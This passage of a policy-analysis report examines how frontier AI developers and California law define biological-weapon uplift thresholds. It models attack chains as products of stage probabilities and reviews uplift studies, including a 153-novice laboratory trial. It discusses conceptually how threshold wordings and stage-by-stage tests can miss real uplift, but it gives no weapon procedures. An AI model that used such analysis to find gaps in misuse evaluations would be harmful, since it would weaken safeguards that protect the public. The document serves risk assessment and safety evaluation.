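The exclusion for public information points somewhat the other way, since legislators evidently did not want to count answers an attacker could have found in a library. But they would have had less need for that exclusion if "materially contribute" already required a decisive difference. This is only modest evidence, because the exclusion for other software also repeats something the definition already implies. A court could settle the question. California's annual review of the law probably will not, because the definitions under review, listed on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, concern which models and developers the law covers.

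The definition concerns risk, so a developer has to judge whether it is met before any attack has happened. The novice from the earlier example, who gets past one stage with the model's help and then fails at another, harms nobody and creates no catastrophic risk. But the developer also has to consider other foreseeable users, some of whom may be able to do everything except the stage at which the model excels. The definition also covers storing a model, which suggests that the developer should consider people who might steal the weights. Help with one stage meets the definition if there is a material risk that someone will combine it with the other stages and cause harm on the required scale.

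### A legal duty below the company's own threshold

In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the frameworks they publish, which describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company can therefore keep a threshold narrower than the legal definition. The table compares that definition with OpenAI's High level, which requires that novices be able to create a known threat.

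| What the model does | OpenAI's High level | Catastrophic risk in California |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a novice past one stage, but the novice still cannot create a weapon | Not reached through this novice | Not through this novice |
| Gives an expert the one stage they lack for creating and using a known weapon | Not reached, because High concerns novices | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material and the help is expert-level |
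| Helps someone who already has a weapon to release it | Not reached, because High ends at creation | Yes, on the same conditions |

The scale of harm can produce the same mismatch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is aimed at harm to thousands of people, whereas the law's threshold is 51 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance uses the figure of 50 but mentions only deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would meet the law's casualty test but not OpenAI's restatement of it.

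Some legal duties apply in these cases even though the model is below the company's threshold. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could breach this duty if it told the public that its model posed no such risk because it was below High, while knowing that the model gave experts material help with a weapon. The duty does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the harm occurred, the developer would have to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial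 danger through catastrophic risk.

Other duties depend more on the company's own framework. With each new model, large developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, but a developer whose model has not reached its framework's threshold may have no commitment under that framework to add safeguards. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to decide, before putting a model on the market, whether its biological risk is acceptable, including the risk from abilities below their risk tiers.

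## How much does help with one stage raise the chance of the whole?

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds, and California's definition depends on whether there is a material risk of mass harm. To apply either, a developer has to judge how far help with one stage changes the chance that the whole attack succeeds. A simple formula shows what that judgement depends on, though no formula can settle it for a real weapon.

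Label the stages A to E, with no letter standing for any particular part of an attack. Let $p_A$ be the chance that a person completes stage A, $p_B$ the chance that they complete stage B once they have completed A, and so on. The chance of completing all five is the product

$$P = p_A \times p_B \times p_C \times p_D \times p_E.$$

This applies the "and" in the whole-chain wording to probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Every number in the worked examples is invented and is not an estimate for any real stage, weapon or group.

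| Chances before the help | What the help changes | Whole chain before | Whole chain after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 at all five stages | One stage rises to 0.9 | 0.00243 | 0.00729 | 3 |
| 0.3 at all five stages | All five rise to 0.6 | 0.00243 | 0.07776 | 32 |
| 0.9 at four stages, 0.01 at one | One easy stage rises to 1 | 0.00656 | 0.00729 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 at four stages, 0.01 at one | The hard stage rises to 0.5 | 0.00656 | 0.328 | 50 |

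How much help with one stage raises the chance of completing the whole chain depends on what limits the person receiving it. Someone with a 0.3 chance at each of five stages has about a 1 in 410 chance of completing them all. Raising one stage to 0.9 triples that to about 1 in 137, while doubling the chance at every stage raises it to about 1 in 13. Someone who is good at four stages and very poor at one might start with an overall chance of about 1 in 150. Perfecting an easy stage raises that chance by 11 percent, while raising the hard stage to 0.5 brings it to about 1 in 3.

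Raising one stage's chance of success from $p$ to $q$ multiplies the chance of the whole by $q/p$. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, help with that stage can multiply the whole by at most $1/p$. That limit is an increase of about 11 percent for a stage at 0.9, however good the AI model becomes, and a hundredfold increase for a stage at 0.01.

The earlier result, that a threshold joining the stages with "or" is reached no later than one joining them with "and", holds when help is all or nothing but can fail when help comes in degrees. Suppose one developer acts when a model triples the chance of success at any single stage, and another acts when it triples the chance of completing all five. Under the formula, a model that doubles the chance of success at every stage multiplies the chance of completing the chain by 32, but never reaches the first developer's threshold. To be sure of acting no later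 than the second developer, the first would have to act when the chance of success at any one stage rises by about 25 percent, because five such rises together triple the chance of completing the chain.

### Shared skills, repeated attempts and alternative routes

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common minimum thresholds across companies, points out that multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact probability of completing the whole chain as long as each one is conditional on success at every earlier stage. Errors arise when testers measure each stage separately and multiply the results.

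Suppose all five stages of an attack require the same skill, and 30 people in 100 have it. Those 30 succeed at every stage, and the other 70 fail at every stage. Testing each stage separately would give a success rate of 0.3, and multiplying the five rates would give a 0.00243 chance of completing the chain. The actual chance is 0.3, more than 120 times as high. Multiplying the rates would also give the wrong estimate of how much help matters. If an AI model does stage A for everyone without teaching the skill, the 70 people who lack it get past A but fail at B, so no more people complete the chain. If the model teaches the skill to half of those 70, 65 in 100 complete the chain.

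Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating each stage separately for each type of actor, so that the estimate already reflects skills that carry over. They still regard it as contested whether such estimates capture the whole effect. In their section on cyberattacks, multiplying expert estimates for each step gives a 0.084 chance of success. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 attempts out of 10, about seven times that rate. The gap is a reason not to treat a product of borrowed estimates as a measurement, although it is not a clean test of the product formula because the expert estimates came from a ransomware scenario and the simulation was about taking over a network.

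Repeated attempts also reduce the factor by which AI help multiplies the chance of success. If the person with 0.9 at four stages and 0.01 at the fifth gets 50 independent tries at the hard stage, their chance of passing it at least once is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.39, and their chance of completing the whole chain without AI is about 0.26. If an AI model raises the chance per try to 0.5, they are almost certain to pass the hard stage, and their chance of completing the chain rises to about 0.66. That is about 2.5 times the chance without AI, compared with 50 times for someone with a single try.

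Persistence therefore shrinks the measured benefit of an AI model. But real tries are seldom independent, and a person who fails because of a misunderstanding may fail the same way every time. An AI model can also make each try quicker or cheaper, which lets the person try more times. A test that allows only one attempt would not detect this benefit.

Some stages can have more than one route. If there are three independent routes, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and the person can try them all, the chance of getting through the stage is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 0.49. Anterola and colleagues warn that a formula allowing only one route understates the danger. Such a formula can also overstate the effect of help. If help triples the chance of one route to 0.6, the chance for the stage rises to 0.74, an increase of about half, whereas the one-route formula would triple it.

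### Different actors, more attempts and worse outcomes

The same improvement at one stage raises the chance of completing the whole chain by very different amounts, depending on the chances of success at the other stages. If a novice has a 0.3 chance at each of five stages, raising one of them to 0.9 increases the chance of completing the chain by about half a percentage point. For a group with a 0.9 chance at the other four stages, raising the fifth from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 39 percentage points, 81 times as much. The chance of completing the chain triples in both cases, so a study that reports only the ratio would not show this difference.

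The composition of the population therefore matters as much as the AI model. In a hypothetical population, 1,000 novices have a 0.3 chance of success at every stage, and 100 other people have a 0.9 chance at four stages but only 0.01 at stage C. If everyone tried once, we would expect about 2.4 successes among the novices and 0.7 among the others. If an AI model raised everyone's chance at stage C to 0.5, those numbers would rise to about 4 and 33. A trial that recruited only novices would show a two-thirds increase in success, while the increase across the whole population would be about twelvefold. Most people in any real population would never try, but the comparison holds as long as the two groups are equally likely to.

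Researchers disagree about whether help has to be decisive by itself. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which argues for stricter EU rules on an AI model built for biology, reports a view that a biological tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it changes the chain single-handedly. It cites a 2020 mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson against this view. They assume a power-law distribution, in which a few cases are very large and most are small, and find that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. The product formula supports this finding, since doubling the chance of success at five stages did more than tripling it at one. But the gain may be small if the eased steps don't include the actor's hardest stage.

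Risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm they do. Anterola and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Risk} = N \times P \times H,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $H$ the expected harm from a success. An AI model that raised each of these by half would multiply the risk by 3.4. Help with a single stage can affect any of the three. It might lead someone to try who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless, or it might let a person do well what they would otherwise have barely managed, which makes a successful attack worse without making it any likelier. A pass-or-fail test of the stage would miss both effects. Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to expected harm, can take account of them, but OpenAI's High level is about enabling novices to create a threat and has no obvious place for an attack that was already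 possible and becomes more severe.

Small increases can build up across successive AI models as well as across stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the build-up across models "risk creep". Five models that each raised the chance of success by 25 percent over the one before would together triple it, even if each increase was too small to cross a threshold whose baseline is updated with each new model.

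### Why uplift ratios from different studies do not multiply

Multiplying the gains measured at each stage can overstate how much an AI model helps with the whole chain, because the stages may depend on the same skill. Suppose five studies, one for each stage, each find that a model raises the success rate from 30 to 60 percent. Each rate doubles, so multiplying the five ratios gives a 32-fold increase. But if all five stages depend on one skill, the same 30 people in every 100 pass every stage without the model and the same 60 pass with it, so the number who complete the chain only doubles.

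Multiplying the stage ratios can also underestimate the effect on the whole chain. In a chain of two stages, A and B, half the people might be able to do only A and the other half only B, so nobody completes both. If an AI model helps one in five people in each half complete the stage they couldn't do, success at each stage rises from 50 to 60 percent, a ratio of 1.2, and the two ratios multiply to 1.44. But the number who complete both stages rises from none to 20 in 100. Separate studies of each stage would show only modest gains and would not reveal this change, because neither would follow the same people through both stages.

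Even careful multiplication of results across stages would require every study to use the same type of participant and the same baseline, and to measure the chance of success. Studies often differ on all of these. Anthropic's published uplift ratios, which Anterola and colleagues collect, compare raw scores for protocols, and a protocol that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, warn that the meaning of evaluation results depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit or document poorly.

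Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain data, variation between settings and the role of tacit knowledge make it harder to measure biological uplift and set credible baselines. Multiplying the ratios also multiplies their errors. If each of five ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly five. If the errors are all in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 32.

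### Published models that combine stages

Economists have used the product structure for decades. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake at any one can ruin the result. The theory is named after the minor part that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. In the model, a worker's skill is the probability of performing a task properly (Collins, *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development*). A crucial assumption is that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker (encyclopedia entry, *O-Ring Theory*).

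Kremer concluded that skilled workers end up working together and that output rises steeply with skill, because a good worker adds most where everyone else is good too. The same help was worth 81 times as much to the skilled group for the same reason. Kremer's evidence is that the theory fits broad economic patterns, such as large income differences between countries and the tendency of firms that pay one occupation well to pay others well. That is reasonable support for a theory of firms, but weaker support for a theory of attackers, who cannot advertise for a missing specialist. If anything, an AI model that supplied the missing skill might be worth more to a secret group than to a firm, because the firm could have hired someone.

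Many published risk chains in biosecurity list steps without a rule for combining them. *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (Brady, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, presents a biological weapon risk chain of this kind. An evaluator can use it to identify which part of the chain a test concerns, but estimating the chance of the whole would also require a probability for each step and an account of how the steps depend on one another. Real planning also does not always follow the order in such diagrams. Someone who fails at one step may return to an earlier one, whereas the product formula would treat the attempt as over.

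Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, also from RAND, went further by asking experts to judge how mature eight technologies were and how each might lower barriers along the path to creating a biological agent. They present this as a demonstration of a repeatable method. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, had earlier set out quantitative and qualitative frameworks for the same general problem.

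When risk models include numbers, the numbers mostly come from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts investigate a question, discuss it, and give a best guess with a confidence interval, and the organisers then aggregate the answers. The experts do this for each parameter at several levels of AI capability, so that a test score can be converted into a probability. According to the paper, there is little value in having experts estimate uplift for a step that is already very likely to succeed, as in the 11 percent case from the table.

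*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links such estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. Where a step needs several techniques, the researchers multiply the chances for each. The researchers acknowledge that the network is too simple to answer every question about how one step's success affects another's, but consider it adequate for estimating the overall chance of an attack. The network could therefore leave out the effect of a skill needed both at the start and near the end, unless the experts happen to allow for it in their estimates for the steps between.

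*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest to including everything discussed so far. Its model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups and has six factors: how many people of a given type there are, what share have the technical ability, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to spread, and how many would die if it did. Righetti estimates the technical and behavioural factors separately for people with different levels of training, then adds the groups together, so the result doesn't depend on novices alone. AI can raise the share who try as well as the share who succeed. The calculation is run many times with values drawn from each factor's uncertainty range.

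Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were close to Righetti's. This is useful evidence that the results are not peculiar to Righetti, but the agreement was not fully independent because the reviewers were assessing Righetti's report and model. The estimates are also very uncertain. The top of Righetti's 90 percent range for annual deaths is more than 200 times the bottom. Righetti also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

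Review cannot replace checking a model against outcomes. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues can compare their estimates with records of breaches and with simulated attacks. For biological attacks, they write, the number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate for the full chain, and the casualties are hypothetical. The probabilities for each stage are structured expert opinion, and better elicitation can narrow them but cannot show that they are right. No existing biological study combines stage-by-stage analysis, coverage of the full chain, an explicit baseline and acceptance across companies.

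For this reason, Anterola and colleagues do not propose a numerical biological threshold that developers could apply today, but they describe what one would look like. Experts would estimate uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would be reached if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, the chance of completing the chain rose by more than a set ratio, for example two. The natural reading is that a doubling or more in one simulated result in ten would be enough. The uplift would also have to be concentrated at the stages that limit the actor, so further gains at stages AI models already handle well would not trigger the threshold. Nobody has yet produced uplift estimates for those limiting stages.

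## Do laboratory bottlenecks make help with single stages harmless?

An AI model can explain a laboratory procedure, but somebody still has to carry it out. If people without laboratory experience nearly always fail at this, however good their instructions, better instructions barely improve their chance of completing an attack. Much of the disagreement over biological thresholds is about whether this is true.

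### Tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes

The strongest evidence that practical work limits attackers comes from the history of state weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes, from technicians to managers. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she says the main barrier they described was expertise, not materials or equipment. One Soviet facility recruited leading scientists in their field, and experienced weapons scientists trained them, but the recruits still needed about five years to learn the specialised work. American scientists, who started with nobody to teach them, told her it took them about two decades.

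Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other facilities were supposed to produce. The producers received extensive protocols and samples, but could not make the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. Production at one site took five years, including three spent adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions.

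In Ouagrham-Gormley's account, individuals, teams and organisations all hold tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills so habitual that they may not know the skills matter. Teams have communal knowledge that no member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisations have ways of working that help or hinder learning. A written protocol contains none of this, and she argues that an AI model's answer is just another written protocol. A novice also cannot tell whether the answer is correct.

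She found that even insiders underestimate the difficulty. When she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could produce a particular weapon, he at first thought it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the whole process, and at each stage he thought of more skills, equipment and people the group would need. In the end he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American scientists changed their minds in the same way. The risk models described earlier rely on expert estimates, which may depend on whether the expert has just gone through the stages in detail.

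Terrorist groups have had less success with biological weapons than states. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons but never caused mass casualties with them. Ouagrham-Gormley gives organisational reasons why such groups fail. Most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise, and secrecy leads them to organise in ways that prevent people from learning from one another. Groups that fail with one biological agent often switch to another they hope will be easier, but have to start again because the expertise does not transfer. She also lists Aum among the programmes in which the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could interrupt work, causing people to move equipment or destroy documents and stock.

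This history is good evidence that a group without the necessary skills gains little from help with one stage, but weaker evidence that such help is harmless in general. The Soviet production sites already had staff, equipment, money, protocols and samples. They lacked some specific knowledge, and once a visiting team had supplied it, they could begin the slow work of adapting the process. That single contribution was valuable because the sites had nearly everything else. The question for AI is whether a model could supply such knowledge in place of a visiting team.

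### The case that the obstacle is overstated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. In an earlier preprint, they wrote more bluntly that existing assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires such knowledge.

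Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. They also consider past efforts to document difficult laboratory work step by step. From these cases they identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance for a demanding test case. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

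The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn hard technical work without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it involved chemicals. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty of biological weapons to living material, which reacts unpredictably to small changes in handling and surroundings. The conversations with the models produced only text, so they show that models can describe the work, but not whether a reader could do it.

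The two sides also mean different things by tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion would follow even if tacit knowledge exists, provided that a persistent person could make up for lacking it with instructions, feedback and practice. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly writes that language models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts reach this conclusion by treating tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips that somebody could write down, which leaves out habits that people can't put into words and knowledge that only a team has.

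Researchers can put beginners in a laboratory and test how much they learn from a model, a search engine and their own mistakes, at least for individual skills.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had no more than ten participants. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject.

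The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so refusals should have hindered participants less than they would an ordinary user. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models.

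Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks: a basic skills exercise, three core tasks that together model how researchers produce a virus, and a measurement task. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and told them what each task should achieve without explaining how. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could make as many attempts as they liked. Assessors did not know who had used a model.

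Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. The models made no detectable difference on that measure.

| Measure | Internet alone | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| One core task, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| The same core task, participants who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
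| All three core tasks, later statistical model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, later statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the core sequence, the interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect on completion for this kind of participant, but not a doubling.

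The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the sequence. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

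### Individual tasks and steps

The results for individual tasks are more favourable to the models. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted all participants. The clearest difference was on one core task, which 68.8 percent of the model group completed, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Among participants who attended nearly every session, that figure was 2.5 percent, below the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also completed this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

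These results deserve some caution. The researchers compared several tasks in more than one set of participants, which raises the chance that at least one comparison looks significant by luck. Excluding people with poor attendance can also upset the balance that random assignment creates, although 64 people remained in each group.

After seeing how few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided to also combine the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86 percent that the effect was positive. The top of the interval is often the most useful number for policy, because Hong and colleagues argue that a larger average effect is unlikely. But 2.62 describes an average novice at an average task, and is not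 an upper limit on how much a model could help an unusually capable person, or help with a task unlike these five.

The estimated effect also does not compound across tasks. The estimate from the same statistical model for the whole core sequence is 1.32, whereas compounding 1.42 over three tasks would give 2.9.

Finally, the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22, but the steps depend on each other, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an early lead carries through to the later steps. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. On this evidence, models probably helped novices start tasks and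 make progress, but did not clearly help them finish the sequence.

### Bad advice and missing skill

The trial only partly supports the natural explanation for the low completion rates, that participants lacked hand skills no chatbot could teach. The researchers had expected one core task to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group completed it with no mentor and no AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to pass on by showing than by telling, which somewhat supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can manage without a teacher.

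Models also gave participants wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

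Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, estimate how much the bad advice mattered. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one core task's planning step, which participants did on a computer before starting the practical work. According to the original data, only 12 of the 56 participants who had planned correctly (21 percent) went on to succeed, so practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

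The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 participants had a workable plan in their final attempt. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41 percent.

The true rate for novices in general may be lower. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who planned correctly may also have been more careful or more able, and that some of those with bad plans might have failed at the practical work anyway. The reanalysis still weakens the argument that practical skill alone limited these novices. A better model can remove an obstacle caused by bad advice, but probably not one caused by a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential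 mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

### Other laboratory findings, and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is more positive about what novices can do. The Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

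This finding is hard to weigh against the trial by Hong and colleagues, because the Institute does not give the number of participants, the tasks or the success rate of any comparison group. Novices can also succeed without a model, as five people in the Active Site internet group did. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since people who are more motivated, or whose experiments last longer because they are going well, have more reason to keep asking questions. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in the one task where they had enough data to check. The Institute's more precise results are for written protocols, where novices with models did much better than those with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in work done entirely on computers.

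No physical laboratory trial using models from 2026 seems to have been published by early November of that year, so the laboratory evidence is more than a year behind the models that developers now have to assess. Almost all of it is also about novices. Experienced people might recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, and they are more likely to have the other skills an attack requires, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much models help them.

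### One null result under two wordings

A developer using a whole-chain wording can treat the result for the core sequence as evidence that the threshold has not been reached. Of the 77 participants with models, 73 failed to complete the three core tasks, under conditions much easier than a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks as separate exercises instead of one continuous project. These omissions strengthen the evidence, because someone who cannot complete these tasks could not carry out a whole attack that includes them.

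The evidence has limits even under this wording. Four people with models completed the sequence, so the trial does not show that the work is beyond every novice. A 5 percent success rate on part of the work falls far short of Amazon's "reliably". But OpenAI's High level specifies no success rate. If success by a small fraction of novices is enough, the comparison with the internet group matters more than the low rate, and that comparison is too imprecise to rule out that models doubled the success rate.

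The trial did not test ideation, acquisition, formulation or release, so it cannot rule out that a single-stage threshold has been crossed. The results for the work it did test mildly suggest uplift. Developers have not set a standard for whether an increase from 55 to 69 percent counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

The answer also depends on how much work counts as one stage. All three core tasks are part of making the material. A developer who counted that work as one stage would find no detectable uplift, even under a single-stage wording. A developer who counted each task separately would find one borderline case, and one who counted each of the 22 steps would find the model group ahead on almost all of them. A single-stage threshold therefore needs to define a stage. Otherwise, two assessors could apply the same wording to the same trial and reach opposite conclusions.

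Models from mid-2025 did not greatly increase the number of novices who finished, but they may have modestly increased the number who got past particular tasks. Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" would be a mistake under either threshold wording.

### Automation, contract services and AI agents

Everyone in the trial did the practical work by hand, with a chatbot as an adviser. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply when people combine models with tools that automate laboratory work. A robot, a paid specialist or a remote laboratory can replace some of a person's practical skill. Tacit knowledge could therefore remain as important as Ouagrham-Gormley says without attackers needing to have it themselves.

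Automated laboratories have achieved this only in narrow settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI systems that act outside a chat window, describes one in which a language model searched the literature, wrote code and directed laboratory equipment across six chemistry tasks. The review treats such systems as evidence that AI can design an experiment, run it, read the results and plan the next one within a particular apparatus. But experts had built the apparatus, and the system also depended on robotics, databases and measuring instruments. The review adds that the researchers behind another automated laboratory had to correct their claims about what it had made. None of these results is close to the full engineering or synthesis cycle that OpenAI's Critical level describes.

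Contract services are more widely available, since companies and universities already pay others to do laboratory work. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, customers can outsource parts of such work and chatbots can help coordinate it. Experts quoted there still think an attack would require significant expertise. Outsourcing also involves people who can refuse an order, ask what it is for or report it. A malicious customer would need less laboratory skill but would have to get past the provider's checks, so the strength of the bottleneck would depend partly on how well providers screen their customers.

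New tools require new expertise to solve the problems they cause, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's research. Someone who pays for laboratory work must still specify it correctly, judge the results and make the pieces fit together. Ouagrham-Gormley calls this last task integration, and regards difficulty with it as one of the main reasons weapons programmes failed. Dividing work among several services could make integration harder.

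AI agents, which use a model to plan a task and operate software tools with little supervision, may reduce that difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may help people choose and operate specialised biological software, interpret its output and coordinate work across several tools. Agents could further reduce the expertise required as cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, become more accessible. The Forum also thinks agents could reduce the practical work of an attack even where the science is no easier. Most of this is expert judgement about the near future. The Forum cites a RAND study in which agents managed initial tasks of selecting and operating biological tools, but this is well short of running a project.

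These changes complicate the baseline in OpenAI's framework, which is a novice with the internet tools of 2021. Suppose a novice with a 2026 model and an automated laboratory does better than that. Part of the improvement comes from the laboratory, which the novice might have used just as well without the model. To measure the model's own contribution, a trial would have to give both groups the same services. But if the services are useful to novices only when a model helps operate them, this trial would miss the danger unless the researchers also ran two groups without the services and compared all four.

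If a contractor does part of the work, it is also unclear whether the customer has created the threat or obtained it. This makes no difference under Anthropic's "create/obtain" wording, but an assessor applying OpenAI's High level would have to decide whether the contractor's work counts as creation.

Help with coordinating the stages is hard to assign to any one of them. An agent might do no better than existing tools at each task and still make the whole project easier by passing results from one task to the next, noticing when they don't fit and changing the plan. Testing each stage separately would then show no uplift, even though more people could complete the chain. The Forum therefore recommends testing agents and biological tools in combination, including on multi-step tasks.

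## What have tests of separate stages measured?

Most published tests measure one part of the attack chain at a time, usually through written answers. These tests are safer and cheaper than laboratory trials, and developers can repeat them with each new model. In 2024 they showed little benefit from AI. Recent models outscore experts on several of them, though it is less clear what those scores imply for a complete attack.

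### The first controlled studies

In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, 50 experts and 50 students attempted five tasks, one per stage, in random order. Half of each group had access to GPT-4. Graders marked each answer out of 10 without knowing whether the participant had used the model, and a 10 for accuracy meant the answer included every key step. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It also raised average completeness, a measure of practical detail, by 0.82 and 0.41 points. There was no evidence that it saved time.

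None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI compared several measures across five tasks and two groups, so it set a stricter standard than usual for each comparison to reduce the chance of finding an effect by luck. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have met the usual standard. With about 25 people in each half of each group, only a very large effect could have met the stricter one. OpenAI acknowledged this problem. Conventional statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger may do more harm.

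Small average gains are also a poor measure of how many people could complete a task. Only a score of 10 counted as success, and on most tasks very few participants scored even 9. A gain of 0.88 can come entirely from better partial answers.

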